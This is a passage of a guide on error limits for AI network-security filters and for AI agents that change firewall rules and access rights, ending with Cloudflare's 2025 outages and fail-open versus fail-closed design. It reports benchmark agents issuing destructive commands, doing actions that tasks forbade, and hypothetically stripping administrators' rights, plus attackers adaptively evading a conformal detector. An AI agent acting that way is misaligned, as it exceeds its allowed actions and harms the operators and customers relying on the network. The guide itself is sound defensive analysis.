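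In a *test ordered by date*, the model is trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, as in real use. If the dates are mixed, the model can learn from events that happened after the traffic it is tested on. Zaro used the earliest 70% of the records for training and the latest 30% for testing. The three models still caught between 96% and 99.8% of known attacks, but their false-positive rates rose above the 1% target, to between 1.4% and 1.6%. If the example company's false blocks exceeded its limit of 200 a day by the same proportion, the help desk would face up to 320 a day. The dataset covers only five days, and the rate on a real network might drift more or less than this, so the company should repeat the test on several periods of its own traffic.

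A test on recorded attacks cannot include the attackers' response to the new filter, because they never encountered it and so never had to adapt when it blocked something.

*Worst-case reporting* gives the lowest detection rate alongside the average. The example company required its filter to catch at least 60% of the attacks in an agreed test set. Zaro's random forest would pass with its average of 76% on unseen families. But it caught only 48% of port scans, 57% of password guessing and 59% of web attacks, so it would fail if the company required 60% in every family. An attacker who can choose a method will choose one of those three. The company would need enough examples of each family to make the comparison fair, and Zaro had only 32 web attacks in each test. A better attack than the testers found could also lower the worst result.

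### What reviewers found in published tests

Buyers often rely on research papers or on vendors' reports that use the same methods. Arp and colleagues checked how sound those methods were in 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over the previous ten years. Two reviewers examined each paper for ten common mistakes, and a third helped settle disagreements.

Every paper contained at least three of the mistakes, in whole or in part. In 90% of the papers, the data did not properly represent the real problem (*sampling bias*). In 73%, the model benefited from information it would not have in practice (*data snooping*), for example because researchers had used the test data to choose its settings. More than half tested only in a laboratory, and more than half did not adequately describe what an attacker might do to the model. The papers discussed only 22% of these problems.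 The reviewers chose the papers as typical examples, not at random. They also gave authors the benefit of the doubt, so the true figures for these papers may be higher.

Arp and colleagues also repeated some of the experiments, including one that tested Kitsune, a detector made of several neural networks, on a recording of a botnet infecting a network of 12 devices. They compared Kitsune with a rule that counted packets in each ten-second window and flagged unusual counts. When each method was allowed to wrongly flag one legitimate packet in 1,000, the counting rule caught 99.6% of the attack packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The infection was so conspicuous in this recording that almost any method would have found it. A company could run the same comparison on a supplier's test data before paying for a complicated model.

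It is hard to tell whether practice has improved since then. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. It checked for nine mistakes and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the mistakes they contained. In one experiment, letting 20% of the test data leak into training raised the F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to make a weaker product look better than a stronger one.

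The two reviews used different lists of mistakes and examined different kinds of paper, so neither the drop from at least three mistakes per paper to at least one nor the fall from 22% to 15.7% is evidence of progress or decline. *SoK* (2026), a review of security models that learn by trial and error, also warns that mistakes that look similar take very different forms in different branches of machine learning.

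*Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (October 2026) is more directly useful for setting an error limit, because it examines what conclusions the published numbers can support. It covers papers on intrusion detectors that run partly on a quantum computer or a simulation of one. The researchers started with 25 papers that an earlier survey had selected for quality. Of these, 21 met their criteria, and they could consult the methods of 15. None of those 15 stated a numerical target for a low false-positive rate.

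The researchers recovered 24 results with usable error rates, all from five papers. Ten described performance on training data. Four came from a paper whose authors had adjusted their method after looking at the test results, and another four lacked the counts needed to calculate a confidence bound. The other six came from two papers, and the researchers could not confirm that the test data in either were independent.

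Only one of the six detectors has test results that support a false-positive rate below 1%, even if the test data were independent. It wrongly flagged 12 of 6,000 legitimate cases, or 0.2%, with an upper bound of 0.32%. None of the six has results that support a rate below 0.1%. The largest sample contained 9,251 legitimate cases, but showing a rate below 0.01% takes at least 29,956, even with no errors. The detectors may be better than these results suggest, but a buyer with the example company's limit of 2 in 100,000 would have no evidence that any of them meets it. The papers come from a small specialist field, so the same proportions may not hold for commercial firewalls.

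The reconstruction did confirm some favourable results. In one paper, a quantum model made 308 false positives, compared with 636 for a random forest on the same number of legitimate cases. But the quantum model missed more attacks (716 versus 685), so the choice between them would depend on how harmful each type of error is.

### From benchmark to live network

Campos found that models scored much lower when the test was more realistic. Campos first tested models on CIC-IDS2017 in the usual way, shuffling all the records and using 70% for training and 30% for testing. The best models reached an F1 of 0.997. Campos then held out whole attacks, so that no model saw any part of an attack before being tested on it. The best F1 fell to 0.596, and the model with that score caught only 47% of attack records.

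Leakage between training and test data may not explain the whole fall, because the original dataset also contains many wrong labels and badly divided records. On the corrected version, still with whole attacks held out, the best F1 was 0.949. Campos also changed the models' settings between the shuffled test and the stricter one. The experiments show that the usual test is unreliable, but not how much of the fall comes from leakage, bad data or the different settings.

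Models also performed worse when moved to another network. Campos trained models on the 2017 dataset and tested them on a similar one from 2018, which used many of the same attack tools on a different network. A random forest caught 68% of attack records and XGBoost caught 24%. When the models were trained on the 2018 dataset and tested on the 2017 one, the random forest caught 40% and XGBoost caught 30%, and nearly half of the random forest's alarms were false.

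One of Campos's successful results is as worrying as the failures. Some models were fairly good at recognising cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants harmful code in a web page. The code is in the text of the web request, but the dataset records only features such as timing and size. Campos suspects the models learned some quirk in how researchers staged the attacks. If so, the models would miss real attacks.

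Gaps in the data can make a detector look better too. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which compares datasets for the energy industry, notes that some contain no traffic from the office network. Intruders often start there before moving to the pumps and valves, and a model trained without examples of this stage may miss it. *ConCap* (2025) reports that industry experts are sceptical of the results researchers claim for intrusion detectors.

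These comparisons are all between recordings, and a fall in performance from one recording to another does not predict how a product will do on a particular live network. Stamp's detector of misused Windows programs is closer to an operator's situation because it ran on clients' computers, where it produced far more false positives than expected. An operator can measure false positives on its own traffic before release, but detection rates on a live network are much harder to obtain because nobody has a full list of the attacks that got through.

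### Conformal risk control

Some methods choose the cut-off in a way that provides a statistical guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced a method of the same name that keeps the average harm from errors below a chosen level, without assuming anything about how the model works or how the data are distributed.

Suppose the example company wants to block at most 2 in 100,000 legitimate connections. It takes a million legitimate connections that played no part in training, scores them with the finished model, and picks the loosest cut-off that satisfies

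(connections above the cut-off + 1) / (connections scored + 1) ≤ limit

With these numbers, at most 19 connections may score above the cut-off. The extra 1 stands for the next, unseen connection. If that connection is just like the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000,001. The filter will block it only if it ranks in the top 20, which has a chance of at most 2 in 100,000. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that without such a correction, chance variation in the sample would invalidate the guarantee.

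The method also works when some errors are worse than others. The company could count a blocked connection to the payments server as 1 and a blocked visit to a news site as 0.01, then limit the average harm. It would add up these harms for all connections above the cut-off and replace the first 1 in the formula with the largest possible harm from a single error. The only other condition is that a stricter cut-off must never increase the harm. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains how to limit missed cases in the same way.

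Conformal risk control guarantees the limit only on average over all the samples the company might have drawn, so the error rate at one particular cut-off can easily exceed it. With 19 connections above the cut-off, there is about a 47% chance that the true rate is over 2 in 100,000. The method of Tong, Feng and Li, which allowed only 12, keeps that chance below 5%. A company that has promised a limit to customers should normally prefer the stricter method. Conformal risk control makes more sense for a company that recalibrates many filters and cares about their average error rate.

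Both methods assume that the next connection will be like those in the sample. Statisticians call this assumption *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old and new connections together would not change the probabilities. The guarantee in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* depends on the same assumption. New office software can violate it overnight, because the filter may give unfamiliar traffic higher scores. The formula would still produce a cut-off, with no indication to the company that the guarantee no longer held.

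Attackers can break the assumption deliberately. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) studies language models that label network traffic. A related conformal method gives each connection a short list of possible labels and guarantees that the list contains the correct label at a chosen rate. The rate stayed close to its target when an attacker practised on a substitute model. But when the attacker could repeatedly query the real model's scores and adjust the traffic, the rate fell by up to 19 percentage points.

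Li offers two remedies. A company that knows how attackers will alter their traffic, and can imitate it, can restore the guarantee by calibrating on altered examples. Otherwise, it can restrict the model to features that an attacker cannot influence, directly or indirectly. None of 180 attempted attacks changed the restricted model's inputs, but the restriction lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points. This approach works only if the company is right about which features the attacker can control.

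The practical response to ordinary changes in legitimate traffic is to recalibrate the filter on recent data and check the result. With a limit of 2 in 100,000, the company can estimate the filter's false-positive rate to within 50% from about two hours of traffic, so it could check for drift every day. With a limit of 9 in 100 million, the same estimate takes 18 days, and much longer if the connections come in groups. By then the company may have installed new software several times, and the estimate would describe a mixture of old and new traffic. The company can verify such a strict limit only on a network that barely changes for weeks or months.

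## Setting limits for AI agents that change firewall rules and access rights

A traffic filter makes millions of similar decisions a day, so a single false-positive rate describes its mistakes fairly well. An AI agent makes far fewer decisions, and they differ much more. Suppose the example company has an agent that makes 50 changes a day to its firewall rules and staff access rights. If the agent misreads a log, a technician loses a few minutes. If it deletes a rule that the online shop depends on, customers cannot pay until someone restores the rule. If it opens the customer database to the internet for an hour, strangers can copy records, and blocking access afterwards does not undo that. An error rate of 1% could include any mixture of these mistakes.

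An agent can also make a situation worse by taking further actions based on its first mistake, as the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). For example, an agent that puts a server in the wrong group may then write five more rules for that group, whereas a filter that misjudges one connection usually judges the next one independently.

### How small error rates add up

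Suppose the agent makes 50 changes a day, and each has a 99% chance of being correct, independent of the others. The chance that all 50 are correct is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%. The agent therefore makes at least one wrong change on about 39.5% of days, and about 180 wrong changes a year.

If a second system checks every change before it takes effect and catches 95% of the wrong ones, only one change in 2,000 is both wrong and missed. The chance of at least one such change in a day falls to 1 − 0.9995^50, or about 2.5%, and the yearly total falls to about nine.

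This works only if the check catches 95% of the errors that this agent makes. Suppose half of them come from misinterpreting the request, and the checker is the same model given the same request. It may make the same mistake and catch none of those errors, while still catching 95% of the others. More than half of all errors would then get through, and the daily chance of a wrong change would be 23%.

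Some checks introduce more errors than they correct. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1 investigate 1,247 security alerts by searching the logs of a recorded network. One version of the agent reviewed its own decisions with its earlier reasoning still available. The review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. Another version wrote its own questions to check its decisions, and it corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong.

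The researchers then built a system in which one agent gathers evidence and commits to a conclusion, a second challenges the conclusion without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third acts as judge. The judge overturned 31 conclusions, all correctly, but all 31 were false alarms, and it never recovered an attack that the first agent had dismissed. On a second recording, the system missed an attack because the first agent's search had found only the original alert, and the other two agents relied on the same incomplete evidence. A check on a firewall change should therefore gather its own evidence, for example by reading the network's settings instead of the agent's summary of them.

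The 50 changes may not be independent either. In *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026), agents had to set up routing in order, starting with addresses, then areas of the network, then links between neighbouring routers. Early errors spoiled the later steps, and some agents kept issuing destructive commands until they ran out of time. When this happens, the chance of a first error stays the same, but that error leads to several more.

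### Measured reliability on routers and firewalls

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 480 tasks in emulated networks, where software imitates several connected routers. Each task states an aim in plain English, and the agent has up to 20 turns to read settings, issue commands and run diagnostics. Hidden tests then check how the network behaves. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with extended reasoning switched off, passed 96.1% of a task's tests on average but passed every test on only 85.2% of tasks. The second figure is the relevant one for an error limit, because a change that meets nine of ten requirements is still faulty. Qwen3-8B, a small model that a company could run on its own computers, completed fewer than 10% of the tasks.

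Some failures had causes other than ignorance of networking. In one, the agent replaced the addresses in the task with its own numbering scheme, which was reasonable but wrong for that network.

Repairing a large network is harder. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 231 faulty networks with between 20 and 754 nodes. GPT-5.2 did best, fully repairing 25.5% of the networks without causing new faults. Across all its attempts, the new faults it caused made up an average of 8.6% of all faults, old and new. Claude 4.5 Opus fully repaired 24.3% of the networks, but its new faults averaged only 3.5% of the total, so the model that repaired the most networks was not the safest. The models could not test a repair before proposing it, but an agent on a real network often could.

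When Twabi and colleagues let agents try out commands, GPT-5 succeeded in only 24% of 75 runs across five tasks, and in 60% of runs on the easiest task. (The paper describes 25 runs of each task, but its totals fit 15 runs per task.) Newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 series, may do much better. An operator should test them on a running network. NetConfEval, a benchmark from 2024, mostly compared models' written answers with reference answers, which can mark a correct answer wrong because two different sets of commands can be equally correct.

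The way an agent issues its changes may matter as much as the model. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on the same job through two interfaces. The job was to add, move and remove sites on a customer's live 25-site network. With a raw command line, the agent failed on all six attempts. With a form-like request that other software validated and carried out as a single transaction, it succeeded on all six and took 3 steps instead of 40. Six successes out of six are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%.

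No run in that study damaged another customer's service. Bracciale and colleagues attribute this to the network, which kept customers separate, rather than to the agents' care. They warn that a careless command could still break a set of rules that several services share. Many company firewalls have such shared rules. They also think a deployable agent would have to cause damage in no more than about one run in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing that would take 300,000 runs without damage, and their largest test had 20 runs per interface.

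Most of these tests concern routing. The closest evidence on firewall rules suggests that a device's acceptance of a rule is weak evidence that the rule is right. In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025), an automatic checker fixed 87.5% of the syntax errors in an agent's configurations within five attempts, but the remaining errors included missing "deny" rules. A firewall that lacks such a rule may run normally while letting in people it should block. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) tested models that write rules for intrusion detectors, and DeepSeek-R1 70B needed an average of 0.76 corrections per rule just to make the rules valid.

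### Access requests and security alerts

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, tested six models on requests by phone apps for access to resources such as the camera or contact list. All six models granted the six requests that were clearly necessary. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 also refused all six that were clearly unnecessary, but Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three. Some models granted unnecessary requests when the reason sounded plausible, such as a booking app asking for the user's location.

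Six correct refusals are weak evidence for trusting an agent that grants access to company files, because its error rate could still be high. The researchers also assumed that no app would try to trick the model, but an intruder who wants access to the payroll system would try to.

Tsegai and colleagues tested several designs for alert triage (deciding which alerts deserve an analyst's attention). The simpler designs dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of 225 attack alerts, while the design with a judge dismissed 3.1% and wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts. By comparison, *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that experienced analysts detect about 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms.

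The comparison favors the agent, because the humans worked on different alerts and the agent's set had attacks that were unusually easy to tell from harmless activity. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A fixed instruction to pass on everything from those two rules would have caught two more attacks than the agent, with no false alarms, though only someone who already knew which alerts were attacks would have chosen it. The agent also missed all three alerts from one of the rarer kinds of attack. The study is good evidence about which design works better on the same alerts, but much weaker evidence about how many attacks an agent would miss elsewhere.

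In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 34 of 35 alerts (97.1%) correctly, but only five of the alerts were attacks, and it missed one of them. With so few attacks, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%.

### Succeeding on average and succeeding every time

An agent with an 80% success rate might always succeed on four-fifths of its tasks, or it might succeed on each task four times out of five. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) distinguishes three measures: the average success rate, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in several attempts, and the share it solves on every attempt. It criticizes the many papers that report only the average, often from a single run. For changes to a live network, success on every attempt matters most, because the company cannot make the change ten times and keep the best result.

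The gap between solving a task once and solving it every time can be very large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. The model Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% on all 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 58.3% of the time on average and solved 46.9% of the tasks on all 20 attempts.

Astra's result is more encouraging than it looks. If it had a 58.3% chance of success on each task, it would solve a task 20 times in a row only about once in 50,000 runs of 20 attempts. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks, and an operator who identifies those tasks can keep the agent away from them.

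Repeating an identical task is not enough to find an agent's failures, because real requests differ in their details. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) gave agents ten variations of each type of task in ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage IT requests. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 78.7% of the time but handled all ten variations of only 40.6% of task types.

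The newest models still have this problem. In *CoworkerBench*, published in November 2026, the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 68.2% of office tasks on a single attempt. Of the 94 tasks with three scored attempts, it solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. In 16 of the 32 tasks it solved only sometimes, the agent did something in a failed attempt that the task required it not to do. None of these three studies tested firewall changes, but they suggest that telling an agent what not to do is an unreliable safeguard.

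### A limit for each class of action

The example company could sort the agent's actions by how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it, and then set limits like these:

| Class of action | Example | Tolerated errors | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up who can reach a server | 5% of answers wrong; no access to systems outside its task | Read-only account; staff check a weekly sample |
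| Propose | Draft a firewall rule | 10% of drafts faulty | Automatic tests, then a person decides |
| Reversible change | Restore an employee's access to an application | 0.05% wrong after checks | Independent automatic check before the change, test of the result afterwards, saved copy of the old settings |
| Irreversible change | Delete an account and its files | None | A named person reviews the change and carries it out |

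The first two limits are loose because a mistake only wastes staff time. If the agent drafts 50 rules a day and five are faulty, reviewers might spend an hour sending them back. Wrong answers to simple look-ups still deserve some attention because the agent bases its proposals on them.

The limit for reversible changes is one wrong change in 2,000, as calculated earlier. At 50 changes a day, this allows about nine wrong changes a year, which the company can bear if staff can undo each one within an hour. Showing that the agent meets the limit takes about 6,000 changes without an error, or 120 days. Until then, the agent should make reversible changes only with a person's approval.

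For irreversible changes, the company could not gather enough evidence to trust the agent to make them alone. Suppose the company makes 20 such changes a year and could tolerate one disaster in a century. That also works out at one error in 2,000, but the 6,000 error-free trials needed to demonstrate that rate would take 300 years. Tests in an emulator would be quicker, but they would not reproduce everything that could go wrong on the real network. The agent can still draft each change and collect the evidence for it.

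The consequence of a change should decide its class. A firewall rule that exposes customer records belongs in the last class because, even if an administrator deletes the rule a minute later, the company cannot recall any copies made in the meantime. Rules that narrow access are usually easier to undo, unless they lock out the people who would have to undo them. A series of small changes can have the same effect, such as when an agent removes administrators' rights one at a time until nobody can restore them. The company should therefore judge the combined result of a task as well as each step.

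The permissions on the agent's account should enforce these classes. If the account has no permission to delete other accounts, the agent cannot delete them even if it misreads its instructions.

### Testing a change against stated rules

Batfish, an open-source program, can test a change before it reaches the network. It reads the configuration files of all the devices, including the proposed change, and calculates where each router would send traffic for each destination. It then compares the result with the company's stated rules. Protogeros and colleagues used Batfish to test four kinds of rule: that traffic can reach a destination, that it cannot, that it passes through a particular device, and that it spreads over a given number of paths.

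Batfish can also check a single list of firewall rules. *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025) used this function to check rules written by GPT-4 and sent failures back to the model for another attempt. Suppose the company forbids connections from the guest wireless network to the payroll server. A trial connection tests one of the server's 65,536 possible ports. Batfish checks all of them, so it would find any port the agent left open. Batfish is also a better independent check than a second language model because it calculates its answer from the settings and is unlikely to repeat the first model's misinterpretation.

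The check can test only the rules the company has stated. Suppose those rules are that guests must not reach payroll and staff must be able to reach email. If the agent is asked to let a supplier into the ordering system and instead gives the supplier access to every server, the change passes because it breaks neither rule. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their tests, which cover only the prohibitions that a task spells out. Some of the 85.2% of tasks that the best model passed may therefore have had untested side effects.

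One remedy is to derive the rules from a working network. Protogeros and colleagues did this automatically and obtained an average of 12,700 rules per network. The company could compare its network before and after each proposed change and list every new connection the change would allow. The supplier's access to hundreds of servers would then stand out. However, this method treats existing mistakes as intended, and it doesn't show whether the company wants a new connection. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) suggests the simpler precaution of screening every proposal for dangerous patterns, such as rules that allow any source to reach any destination.

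Someone also has to translate what the company wants into a specification that a program can test. In the GPT-4 study, the model wrote this specification too, and the user checked it by hand, which is easy for one short rule but much harder for a whole firewall. *AutoCedar* (2026), a system for writing access policies, links each sentence of the original request to the checks and policy rules that came from it, so a reviewer can spot a sentence that has no check.

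Even with complete rules, the accuracy of Batfish's results depends on its model of the network. Protogeros and colleagues note that verification tools cover a limited set of protocols and sometimes model complex behaviour wrongly. Traffic analysis also will not catch an access rule that relies on a staff group that includes outside contractors, as in the earlier example.

### What human approval adds

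A person can judge whether the company wants a change, which verification does not settle. People are less good at working out what a rule does by reading it. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to access policies. On the hardest part of the task, their accuracy rose from 39% to 93% when they used a tool that works out exactly which requests a policy would allow and describes them in readable form. If a reviewer caught the agent's errors at those rates, the chance of at least one wrong change in a day would be 26% without the tool and 3.4% with it.

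People also approve requests they should refuse. Participants in the study by Groschupp and colleagues refused only 55% of the clearly unnecessary requests. The researchers suspect that participants trusted the apps for being well known, and employees may well trust an agent their own company has installed.

Neither study followed reviewers long enough to show approval turning into a habit, but it is likely. If 99% of the agent's proposals are correct, a reviewer who sees 50 a day meets a faulty one every two days on average. Spending ten minutes on each proposal would take more than eight hours a day, while approving them all unread takes little time and is right 99% of the time. A more accurate agent makes the problem worse, because the reviewer has even less reason to expect a fault.

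The company can reduce the problem by sending people fewer decisions. Verification can reject proposals that break a stated rule, and reversible changes no longer need approval once the agent has met the error limit for them. For the remaining changes, reviewers should see the effect, such as "the supplier will be able to reach 340 servers", next to the original request.

The company should also measure how many faults its reviewers catch, by mixing deliberately faulty proposals with the real ones and blocking any of these that a reviewer approves. A reviewer who catches 59 in a row probably catches at least 95% of faults of that kind. If reviewers catch only half the faults, the chance of at least one wrong change in a day is still 22%.

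## Designing the system to tolerate its own errors

Even with good checks and careful reviewers, some wrong decisions and faulty changes will reach a live network. How much harm they do depends on the infrastructure around them. In late 2025, Cloudflare had two large outages in which a small mistake spread across its network within minutes. The company then spent months changing how its systems behave when something fails.

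### The outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a person rather than an automated program (a bot). Low scores indicate bots, and customers can write rules that block low-scoring requests. The model depends on a *feature file*, which lists the traits it uses to make each prediction. Cloudflare rebuilds this file from a database every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, so the model keeps up with new bots.

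At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the permissions on that database to make access to it more secure. According to Cloudflare, the outage then developed as follows:

1. The query that built the feature file asked for the columns of a table by the table's name, without specifying a database. After the change, the query could also see an underlying copy of the table in a second database, so it returned duplicate rows.
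2. The duplicates pushed the file past 200 features. The model used only about 60, but the proxy (the software that passes requests between visitors and websites) reserved memory for at most 200.
3. Cloudflare's newer proxy had no way of handling a file over the limit. It crashed, and visitors saw an error page.
4. The older proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked people.

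One detail remains unclear. Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120.

The cause was hard to find because engineers were updating the database in stages. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part, so websites failed, recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's status page, which the company hosts elsewhere, also went down by coincidence, and some of the team suspected an attack. The team did not focus on restoring an old feature file until 13:37. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had a good one in place worldwide at 14:30. ChatGPT, Spotify and X were among the sites affected, according to Axios' *Cloudflare crashed. So did your favorite internet sites* (2025).

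The fault also spread to products that had little to do with bots. Most people who tried to sign in to their employers' applications through Cloudflare's Access service got an error page, although those already signed in could continue. Many customers could not log in to change their Cloudflare settings, because the login page relied on a bot check that had stopped loading. The email filter was much less affected. It kept delivering mail but caught less spam, because it temporarily lost a source of information about the reputation of internet addresses.

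Cloudflare's posts give different lengths for the outage. The incident report puts the start at 11:20 in its text and 11:28 in its timeline, so the main failure lasted 190 or 182 minutes. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan published a month later, gives "approximately two hours and ten minutes" without explaining the difference. The incident report's longer figures are backed by a detailed timeline and are safer to plan with.

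### What the model's error rate leaves out

The November outage was a component failure. Nothing in Cloudflare's account suggests that the model had become worse at recognising bots, so even a careful check of its false-positive rate would not have warned a customer that the proxy could crash or that every visitor could score zero.

Failures of this kind can easily block more legitimate connections than the model's own mistakes do. The example company handles about 6,900 connections a minute and allows its filter 200 false blocks a day. A fault that stopped all its traffic for 190 minutes would stop about 1.3 million connections, as many as the filter may wrongly block in 18 years. If such a fault happened once every two years, it would stop nine times as many legitimate connections as the filter may wrongly block in that time.

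The company would therefore gain more from shortening outages than from improving the model. Halving the model's false blocks would save 73,000 connections over two years, while halving the length of the outage would save about 660,000. To keep outages within half of its error limit, the company would have to hold complete failure to about five minutes a year.

### The December outage and the repairs

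The second outage began while Cloudflare was protecting customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall needed to inspect larger requests, so engineers gradually released a change that raised the amount of each request it held in memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. During the release, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, and they turned it off because nobody needed it at the time.

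On 5 December, Cloudflare disabled a rule with a *kill switch*, a control for quickly turning off a rule that misbehaves. The change took effect on every server within seconds. Cloudflare had used the kill switch before, but never on a rule that ran another set of rules. The older proxy correctly skipped the rule, but then looked for the results the rule would have produced, found none and returned an error. This bug had been in the code for years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of its web traffic.

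Both outages followed a change of settings that reached the whole network almost at once. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, and reversed a release automatically if something went wrong. It had not taken the same precautions with settings, although a bad setting can break a proxy as thoroughly as bad code. The company began to fix this after the November outage but had not finished by 5 December.

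Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the work was complete. The main changes address different stages of the two outages:

- If a system cannot read its new settings, it keeps using the last ones that worked, where possible. This is called *failing stale*. Where no usable old settings exist, engineers have reviewed each case and chosen whether the system should fail open or closed.
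- A new tool, Snapstone, releases changes of settings gradually, monitors the effects and automatically restores the old settings if it detects a problem.
- Some services now run as separate copies for different groups of customers. In the service that runs customers' own programs, free customers receive each change first.
- Staff have backup ways to get access to 18 key services when the normal sign-in system fails. More than 200 employees practised using the emergency procedures in a drill on 7 April.

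Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, since a proxy that rejected the oversized file and kept the old one would not have crashed. But Cloudflare already understands those two faults, so the claim is weaker evidence of how the network would cope with an unfamiliar one. The company has also turned its lessons into rules for programmers, such as requiring software to check its inputs before using them. AI tools review new code against these rules and flag possible violations for people to examine.

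### Choosing whether to fail open, closed or stale

Official guidance and Cloudflare's practice appear to conflict on what a broken filter should do. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a general catalogue of safeguards, includes a control called Fail Secure. The control, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(18) Fail Secure*, requires that a failed firewall or gateway not let outside information in, which usually means failing closed. Cloudflare's bot filter, however, now fails open if it can use neither its new settings nor its old ones.

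Both can be right, because a bot score is usually one check among several. Requests that pass without a score can still go through the fixed firewall rules and the website's own login page. If the only barrier around a confidential database fails open, nothing else stops an intruder. The choice therefore has to be made separately for each component, and an organisation can work through it in six steps:

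1. Name the component and the failure. Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* reproduces a NIST control that has organisations specify both, along with the state the system should fail to. "The filter breaks" is too vague, because unreadable settings, a crash and a stream of nonsensical scores may each need a different response.
2. Find out whether the component can keep using its last working settings, and decide how old they may become. If they are safe for long enough to make a repair, fail stale.
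3. Otherwise, estimate what an hour of failing open and an hour of failing closed would cost, taking into account the defences that would still work.
4. Consider whether an attacker could cause the failure deliberately. If so, failing open offers a way in, and failing closed offers a way to shut the service down.
5. Look for a partial service that avoids the worst of both, such as allowing people to read records but not change them.
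6. Write down the choice and the reasons, set an alarm for when the component enters this state, and test it by breaking the component on purpose.

#### A bot filter

A bot filter on a public website can usually keep running on its last working feature file when an update fails. With yesterday's file, the filter will miss some new bots but still recognise most of the old ones. Cloudflare estimates in its repair plan that if it had fallen back to sensible default settings in November, it would at worst have lost the latest fine-tuning of its model.

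If there is no old file, failing open would probably cost the example company less than failing closed. Its filter normally stops 90 attacks a day, or about four an hour. At $50,000 each, letting them through for an hour would cost about $190,000. Stopping all of the roughly 417,000 connections in that hour would cost $21 million at $50 each. That estimate is probably too high, because one person may open many connections, but failing open would still be cheaper at $1 each. The comparison would change if attackers noticed the failure and sent many more attacks, so the company should still limit how many requests each visitor can make and keep stricter checks on its login page.

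The software also has to distinguish a missing score from a low one. In November the older proxy failed to produce proper scores and recorded zeros, which customers' rules treated as strong evidence of a bot. A filter designed to fail open would have the same problem if it recorded missing scores as zeros. It is safer to label such requests "not scored" and require every rule to specify how to handle them.

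#### An administrator's sign-in

The same reasoning leads to a different choice for the system that checks administrators' sign-ins. If it fails open, anyone with an administrator's stolen password can change the firewall, create accounts and delete the records of doing so. If it fails closed, administrators cannot repair whatever has gone wrong. Cloudflare had a version of the second problem in both outages, when its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed.

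Failing stale, which means continuing to use the last saved list of permissions, helps for a few hours. Administrators who have already signed in can keep working, as users of Cloudflare's Access service did in November. The time limit matters because the old list may still include someone the company has since dismissed.

New sign-ins should fail closed, with a separate way in for emergencies. For example, two administrators could each use a physical security key kept in a safe, and the system could alert the head of security whenever someone uses one. The emergency route must not depend on the component that has failed. An emergency account would be useless if its login page loaded the same broken bot check as the ordinary one. Administrators also need to practise, because few people can follow an unfamiliar procedure quickly during an outage. Before its repairs, Cloudflare had restricted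 emergency access to a handful of people and a limited set of tools.

#### A control network

On a network that controls physical equipment, whether a failed boundary device should permit or block all communications depends on what the equipment is doing. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) leaves this choice to organisations and warns that valves failing in the closed position may interfere with cooling.

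Suppose a chemical plant has one AI filter between its office network and its control network, and another between the controllers and the cooling pumps. The first can fail closed, blocking all traffic, if the plant can run for a day without the office. The second should fail stale, continuing to allow the messages on its last approved list. That list stays useful for a long time because traffic on a control network rarely changes. If the list is lost too, the filter should probably let commands through, since blocking them could overheat the plant within minutes.

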